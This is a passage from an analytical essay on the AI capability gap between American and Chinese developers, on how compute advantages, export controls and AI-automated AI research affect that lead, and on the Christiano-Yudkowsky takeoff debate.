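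The British and American institutes found a wider gap in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In a second test, the models had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is the ability to run any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

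By early September, Kimi K3 ranked tenth on the Vals Index, which tests practical work by AI agents, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Its third place seven weeks earlier was on a different test. In the same analysis, RedMonk still placed Kimi K3 just behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, and third on a well-known coding benchmark, so most of the apparent fall comes from the change of test. Rankings are also a poor measure of a gap, because a few new American releases with nearly equal scores can push a model down several places while its distance from the top hardly changes.

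The clearer decline came in the autumn. In November, Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still the best Chinese entry on the revised Artificial Analysis index, but models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between it and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, because the model could find software flaws and build working attacks on its own. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's in-house version of the capability index, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

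Anthropic estimated that its rate of progress had risen to as much as 4.28 times the earlier rate, depending on where the new trend began. Two months at that pace equal 8.6 months at the old one, which is the basis for the estimate that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two. A simpler calculation gives about six months, the time an eight-point rise would have taken at the earlier trend of 15.7 points a year. The jump was smaller still on Epoch's public scale, where Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 and scaling01 converts Mythos Preview's result to about 161, with a range from 158 to 166.

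That jump is also measured from Anthropic's own previous model, and OpenAI's models were closer to the new score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on April 23. Sixteen days after the announcement, an American rival had released a model that scored less than two points lower, well within the margin of error.

Mythos Preview's advantage in cybersecurity was larger. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to figures reproduced by Mediafax. The first Chinese model to come close was GLM-5.3, in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on that test and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic ran the comparison, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3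 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models with similar skills had arrived.

A Chinese company thus took four to five months to match Mythos Preview on its best-known skill. In July, scaling01 projected that matching its general capability would take longer. If Moonshot and Z.ai each kept to their own trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's overall score in late December, almost nine months after its announcement. The trend for all leading Chinese models put the date at March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. These forecasts resemble the catch-up time defined earlier, although here the leader does not stop. They are about twice the calendar lag that scaling01 found for Kimi K3.

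### Why more computing power buys only a limited lead

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours. This advantage gives it a lead of only several months because capability rises slowly with computing power.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly as compute increased:

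error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute reduces the error by only about 11%, and sixteen times reduces it by about 13%. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their own model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text, and did better on most tests. Their formula also includes an amount of error that no amount of compute removes.

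Developers have since found large gains in post-training that neither paper covers. But it still holds, as both papers found, that each further step in capability requires a developer to multiply its compute rather than add a fixed amount. Adding 1,000 chips to 1,000 doubles the total, but adding 1,000 to 16,000 increases it by only about 6%.

This makes it possible to convert an advantage in compute into a lead in time. Suppose that the leader has k times the follower's compute, that both use equally good algorithms, and that the effective compute of both grows by a factor of G each year. The lag is the number of years, T, that the follower needs to grow by a factor of k. So G^T = k, and

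lag in years = ln k / ln G

A common value for G is 12, the product of two growth rates that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of compute about three times as useful each year. With k = 16, the lag is 2.77 / 2.48 = 1.12 years, or a little over 13 months. 80,000 Hours cites a matching estimate from researchers who considered only computing power.

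The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so each extra chip adds less time. If the leader went from 16 to 32 times the follower's compute, it would gain another 3.3 months. To double its lead to about 27 months, it would need 256 times the follower's compute. A larger G shortens the lead, as in the earlier example of the shared tool.

There is good reason to think that G has risen since the estimate of 12, which predates the spread of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend line by how well each predicted later scores. For the capability index, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

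Epoch did not convert this into a new value for G. If index points rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a trend twice as steep doubles ln G, which squares G from 12 to 144, and a trend three times as steep cubes it to 1,728. The table lists the lag in months for each value.

| Leader's advantage in compute | G = 12 | G = 144 | G = 1,728 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
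| 16 times | 13.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 50 times | 18.9 | 9.4 | 6.3 |

The two right-hand columns are rough. Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely, and it found the acceleration in tests dominated by programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on unfamiliar machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

### Why the observed lag is about half of 13 months

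According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. A 16-fold advantage in computing power could explain that whole gap if progress is fast enough. The advantage would amount to a lead of 6.7 months if G, the factor by which effective computing power grows each year, were 144.

80,000 Hours gives a different explanation, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. These two figures are equivalent in the formula, so their agreement is not extra evidence for either. Four times the chips would cut the American advantage from 16 to 4, and because 4 is the square root of 16, the lag would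 halve at any value of G.

The two explanations can't both hold at full strength. If G were 144 and distillation were also worth four times the chips, Chinese models would be only 3.3 months behind, which is shorter than nearly every measured lag. The choice of tests may also account for part of the difference between the measured lag and the 13 months that compute alone would give. On private benchmarks the lag is 8 to 10 months, or 60% to 75% of those 13 months, which leaves less to explain.

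The 16-fold ratio is a weak starting point because it compares national stocks of chips, while individual companies train the models. Several companies split the American stock and use much of it to serve customers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot, the Chinese company's main AI product, has in a month. But the puzzle remains even if we compare companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A tenfold advantage is still worth 11 months when G is 12.

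Individual training runs fit the formula even less well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5 and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. The American company xAI may have used 120 times as much compute for Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, which scored one point less and came out five months later. Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Even so, companies evidently differ a great deal in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, and the formula does not allow for any such difference.

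Measuring the lead in months also leaves out the chips that run a model after training, as scaling01 points out. China could match the leaders on every benchmark and still run far less AI.

### Export controls and the supply of chips

China is short of compute partly because of American policy. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for producing chips, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked it from selling them to China. Since December 2024, American rules have also barred sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

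The gap in the compute each country can use is smaller, at 16 times, because Chinese companies get most of their compute from American chips. They buy some of these chips legally. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to hold off. Chinese firms then bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. Smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, in one case by replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

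Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to restricted chips. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips but did not stop them from renting the same chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers from Beijing flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home.

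80,000 Hours reports that American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Without them, China would have a third as much, and the American advantage in computing power would rise from 16 times to about 48 times. By the formula, that would add five or six months to the lag when G is 12, and a little under three months when G is 144. Adding the smaller increase to the observed lag of six and a half months gives about nine months, the same figure as in the November reports. However, the figure in those reports also depended on tighter protection against distillation, and the reports included no calculation.

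Limits on renting chips can take effect faster than limits on selling them, because a company keeps the chips it has bought but loses rented ones when the contract ends. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had already delayed its releases because it lacked advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now had unused capacity.

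## Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

Extra chips gain the leader only a few months, but its own models may give it a second advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI already use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and the company with the better model might do this work faster than its rivals. Premise 2, that a lead holds or grows once AI does AI research, depends on how large the speedup is and whether the follower gets it too.

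### The feedback loop

A company's researchers can use a new model as soon as it is trained, often months before customers can. They give it work that would have taken them hours or days, such as coding an experiment, launching it, watching for failures and analysing the results. This lets them test more ideas each month. The ideas that work go into the next model, which arrives sooner or is better as a result, and that model can do a larger share of the research.

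Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that other technologies have had similar loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But a new chip takes years to manufacture, while a company can put a new model to work almost as soon as training ends. AI could also do far more of the work than chip-design tools do. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

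More research labour doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which yields a gain only once. Whether the loop of AI improving AI speeds up or fades depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

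This example assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. It also assumes that the next doubling of cumulative effort takes a year and that the workforce grows only at the end of each doubling. If r is 1, software quality and the workforce both double in that year. The following doubling takes twice as much work, but the workforce is twice as large, so it also takes a year and progress is steady. If r is 2, the workforce quadruples after the first year, and the next two doublings take six months and three months. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4 times, and the next two doublings take 17 months and two years.

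Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Tadepalli both start from a standard equation in the economics of growth. With A for software quality and L for research labour,

speed of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. λ is at most 1 and falls as researchers duplicate more of one another's work. β is higher the faster new ideas become hard to find. If AI running on a fixed stock of chips supplies all the research labour, L is proportional to A, and the speed of improvement is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is exponential when λ equals β and faster than exponential when λ is larger. In this simple version r is λ/β, so the threshold for runaway growth is r = 1.

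### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial.

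Earlier work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also assumed full automation. Tadepalli drops that assumption and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Models with only one kind of labour imply that enough first-year computer science students could out-research Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. In his model, an explosion needs a return above 1 on both kinds of improvement. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

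Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that the return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency is probably the tighter limit, and its central estimate is barely above the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

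Others have estimated the loop's current strength. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly calculates that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. The futurist and novelist Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The published evidence therefore leaves a software-only explosion about as likely as not, and doesn't suggest that one has begun.

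In Tadepalli's model, a small lead in capability produces a large lead in research only when AI labour is very plentiful. Suppose that the leader's AI can do 90% of research tasks and the follower's 80%, and that the two companies are otherwise identical. If each company's AI labour is equivalent to ten times its human staff, the leader gets about 11% more research done. If it is equivalent to a thousand times the human staff, the leader gets four times as much done, because the follower's staff have twice as many tasks that only they can do.

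### The objection that experiments need compute

Researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests need chips. A company with a million automated researchers could still run only as many experiments as its data centres can hold. Tadepalli's model omits this limit because it includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments or training.

Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Wu on how far research labour can replace compute. On the limited data available, a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about which methods work at full scale, yet researchers have used the scaling laws described earlier to predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones. The research itself might also produce better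 methods of prediction.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the supply of compute had risen at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from either. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

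If experiments are the main limit on progress, a better automated researcher helps a company little, and the company with the most chips improves fastest. Two American companies with similar data centres would stay close even if one had a much better model. A Chinese company with a tenth of the chips would not catch up just by building an equally good automated researcher.

Training also takes time, with the longest runs now lasting three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Automated researchers can't use a model until its training ends, however many of them there are. Companies can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run.

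### What runaway growth would do to a six-month lead

If r stays above 1, the equation gives a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date, T. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that the curve can reach infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The simplest curve of this type is

capability = 1 / (T − t)

where t is the present date and both dates are in months. A follower on the same curve six months behind has a capability of 1 / (T − t + 6), so the leader is 1 + 6/(T − t) times as capable. Twenty-four months before T, that is 1.25 times. One month before T, it is 7 times. The calendar lag is still six months. Under exponential growth the ratio would not have changed at all, so only growth that is faster than exponential widens the gap in this sense.

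Nobody expects capability to become infinite. Ord compares such a curve to early population growth, which fits an exponential well until overcrowding flattens it. Suppose a physical limit stops the leader one month before T, at a capability of 1, and the follower continues along the same curve to the same limit.

| Date | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 24 months before T | 1.25 |
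| 12 months before T | 1.5 |
| 6 months before T | 2 |
| 1 month before T, when the leader stops | 7 |
| 1 month after T | 5 |
| 4 months after T | 2 |
| 5 months after T | 1 |

The leader is at least twice as capable for ten months and at least five times as capable for only two and a half months. If the growth is real but limited, the leader is far ahead only temporarily and has to use its advantage before the gap narrows.

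The size of the peak depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability followed 1/(T − t)², which the same family of equations allows, the leader would be 1.56 times as capable as the follower 24 months before T and 49 times as capable one month before. If each generation of models took a fixed three months, the follower would be two generations behind throughout. The gap would then be fourfold if every generation were twice as good as the last, and it would widen only if the improvement from one generation to the next grew. A follower with fewer chips might improve more slowly or level off at a lower capability, in which case the gap would shrink without closing.

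Ord lists a wider gap between the leader and its rivals as one of the dangers of AI that improves AI. With such AI, a rival a few months behind would be further behind in capability, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI that does AI research is already speeding up a leading company comes from METR, the group that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5. It saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report at length ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better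 AI).

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on the company's in-house version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. It is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October.

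METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI, which on a simple reading means that AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. METR was very uncertain about this guess and thought that other causes had contributed substantially in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

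Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where people using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an Anthropic survey in May, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In a 2025 trial, METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, even though the developers believed the tools had sped them up. The trial is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed, though it is out of date as a measure of the tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described new data on how AI accelerates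 software developers.

The study's main weakness is that outsiders can't check it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, Anthropic knows something about speeding up research that its rivals don't, and private progress of this kind lengthens a lead.

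The finding about training compute is also consistent with another explanation. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, points out that companies have enormously increased the compute they use to run models, which is the compute Anthropic's coding agents use. Some of the gain that METR attributes to AI would then come from spending on this compute, and a competitor with enough money could buy much the same gain.

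### How much faster researchers have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. This is because faster researchers improve only the algorithms, not the growth in training compute. At the growth rates given earlier, fourfold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

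Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and models progress as rising only with the square root of research labour when the supply of experiments is fixed. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about ten times the labour. She calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to the figure from the staff polls.

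The square root shrinks the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader's AI makes its researchers ten times as fast and the follower's makes its researchers five times as fast. Both have the same compute for experiments, and both quadruple their training compute each year. The leader's algorithms then improve 1.4 times as fast as the follower's, but its total progress, which includes the shared growth in training compute, is only about 1.26 times as fast. If the two start level and nothing leaks, the follower is about two and a half months behind after a year. A follower with no AI help would be about six months behind.

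An automated researcher twice as good as a rival's would lengthen a lead only slowly if experiments matter as much as Cotra assumes. The lead would grow faster if both companies' research kept accelerating, which Cotra thinks might happen. Her extrapolation of the present trend, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own measurements

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour. In June, they were still doing less work than the humans. The agents still rarely did high-level planning.

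In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

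Those rates measure how much work agents do, not how fast models improve. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't establish faster scientific progress, and that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. The key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from humans, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some specialists in pretraining, the main training stage, said they had worked out solutions with Codex.

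Anthropic's figures have risen even faster. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor.

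Work inside a company is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the length of task that AI can do with 80% reliability by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. His adjusted figures for real tasks are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. This also matters for METR's result, because the index behind it is made up of tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and Anthropic may be speeding up less on other tasks.

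OpenAI also gives its AI less credit than METR gives Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks how well each of the company's models predicts text and finds that improvement accelerated steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. But it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and it thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's mathematical results came in a similar rush once a model passed a certain level. If research goes the same way, the first company past that level would have the advances to itself until the others reached it, so even a short lead in calendar time could be very valuable.

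### A widening lead or a shared speed-up

If Anthropic had doubled its pace since October 2025 and OpenAI had not, Anthropic would have gained 14 points on OpenAI in the index by October 2026. That is a year of progress at the rate Epoch AI gives for the frontier since late 2024. But the two companies' best released models tied for first place that month.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic started from behind. After the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch's index and might just have caught up. Naam agrees that much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic reaching the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A follower catching up is evidence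 against the idea that a gap can only widen.

OpenAI may have sped up as well, though the index shows only a small increase. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% more than Epoch's figure of 14. This comparison could understate the change, because the two periods overlap and Epoch's starts after reasoning models had already raised the pace.

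The top of the ranking has not become more stable either. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points. If every leading company doubled its pace, a two-point capability gap would equal less than four weeks of progress. The real race is close to the earlier example of two developers who rent the same research assistant, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell their coding agents.

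The evidence so far therefore fits an unequal speed-up across the leading American companies better than it fits one company pulling away. But a private gain would be slow to show up in rankings of released models. Anthropic trained its three withheld models in the last few months of the period METR studied, OpenAI has also withheld models, and nobody outside the companies has published a comparison of the two companies' withheld models.

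Companies with less money and fewer chips may be getting a much smaller share of the speed-up. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices because it runs its agents on its own models, but a competitor without models as capable would have to pay them or use weaker agents. None of the Chinese companies has released comparable figures, so the effect of automated research on the gap between the United States and China is still unmeasured.

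## How a slightly weaker system can be used to build a stronger one

The main objection to premise 3 is that, to build something better, a follower needs only a model that can do a useful part of the research, even if it isn't the world's best. The objection works only if AI improves gradually and a model can help produce one better than itself.

### Christiano's continuity argument

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone builds the worse version first. He expected the same of an incredibly intelligent AI. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the better AI would. The first developer to build the better AI would then face competitors that already had powerful AI.

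Under a test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, so such a takeoff is slow only compared with one in which the one-year doubling comes first.

Christiano also had an economic reason to expect close competitors, which he and Yudkowsky discuss in a published chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed it, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors therefore have a strong motive to fund the earlier system.

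Hanson had defended a related view in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He compared the arrival of AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades and each invention became a starting point for others. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which now looks unlikely. Christiano also expected gradual progress, but on a much shorter timescale and without assuming brain copies. He still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

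### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that a precursor will exist but doesn't think it has to matter. A precursor can contain 95% of the final system's ideas but have far less than 95% of its ability, and a small loss of ability can remove most of the practical effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their powered aeroplane, but these were not just slower versions of it. No cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

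Yudkowsky's main example is that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans have had a far greater effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release large unused potential. He argued that AI companies aim directly at usefulness and would make such a change as soon as they found it. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a modest change in design can open up many fields at once.

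Events since then support part of each position. Epoch AI's general index has risen along fairly straight lines, as Christiano would expect. But in November 2026 Christiano said that AI had produced a surge of mathematical advances in October that surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Evidently, a steady rise in capability can produce a sudden rise in results when many unsolved problems were only slightly too hard for earlier systems.

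Yudkowsky used an analogy to nuclear reactors to argue against Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and a reactor with a factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001.

The analogy holds only over many rounds. After ten rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk by 1% and one with a factor of 1.001 has grown by 1%. After 10,000 rounds, the first has almost died out and the second is about 22,000 times larger. A round takes a small fraction of a second in a reactor, but it still takes weeks or months in AI development, where a round is one model helping to build the next. Crossing the threshold would therefore separate two developers sharply only if AI rounds became much shorter. Astral Codex Ten adds that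 a reactor loses neutrons and AI research has no obvious equivalent, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is past the threshold in some sense.

The length of the mediocre stage is still in dispute. Yudkowsky thought it might precede the great stage by a month or even an hour, while Christiano had years in mind. In a race, what matters is how the length of this stage compares with how far the follower is behind in calendar time. If the stage lasts two years and the follower is six months behind, the follower has had a mediocre AI researcher for 18 months when the leader gets a great one. If the stage lasts one month, the follower doesn't yet have even a mediocre one when the leader gets a great one.

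Loosely defined, the stage has already lasted about five years, since OpenAI's first Codex model was helping programmers in 2021, which is far longer than any of the measured lags. Defined more strictly, as the step from partial to nearly full automation, it could be shorter than a six-month lag, which would be worse for the follower. The share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with little supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of Tom Davidson's model, reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones speed it up many times, so the last stages before full automation shrink the most.

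### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano now thinks progress could be very fast. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He based this on AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and on METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

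BetaKit reports that he considers machine learning similar to mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power, and asks what would happen if machine learning had the same surge. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel arguing that AI research, like mathematics, contains many easy gains for a system that is extremely persistent and knows the field.

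This is a large change from 2023, when Christiano put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 15%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that his most obvious error was that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated". Mowshowitz comments that, apart from the timing, the picture is remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016.

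The mechanism has changed little, since Christiano always expected AI to speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, then radically. His 2018 prediction that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one is more doubtful, because the four-year doubling has not begun. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the prediction could hold only if building factories and power stations delayed the boom by several years. But Christiano never ruled out the fast case, so giving it substantial weight now is a smaller reversal than it looks.

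### How a model can help to produce a better one

A model can help teach a successor things that it doesn't know itself. The usual method is to have the model generate many candidates and then select among them with something more reliable, such as a training run, a program that tests code, a proof checker or a longer calculation by the same model.

Research code is the simplest case. In 2025, Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One of these changes made an important step in training Gemini 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. The models needed to find a good change only occasionally, because the test discarded the bad ones. In early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can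 now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI systems could often complete very large software projects when the result was easy to check, but could reliably complete only much shorter ones.

Repeated attempts also let a weaker model match a stronger one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

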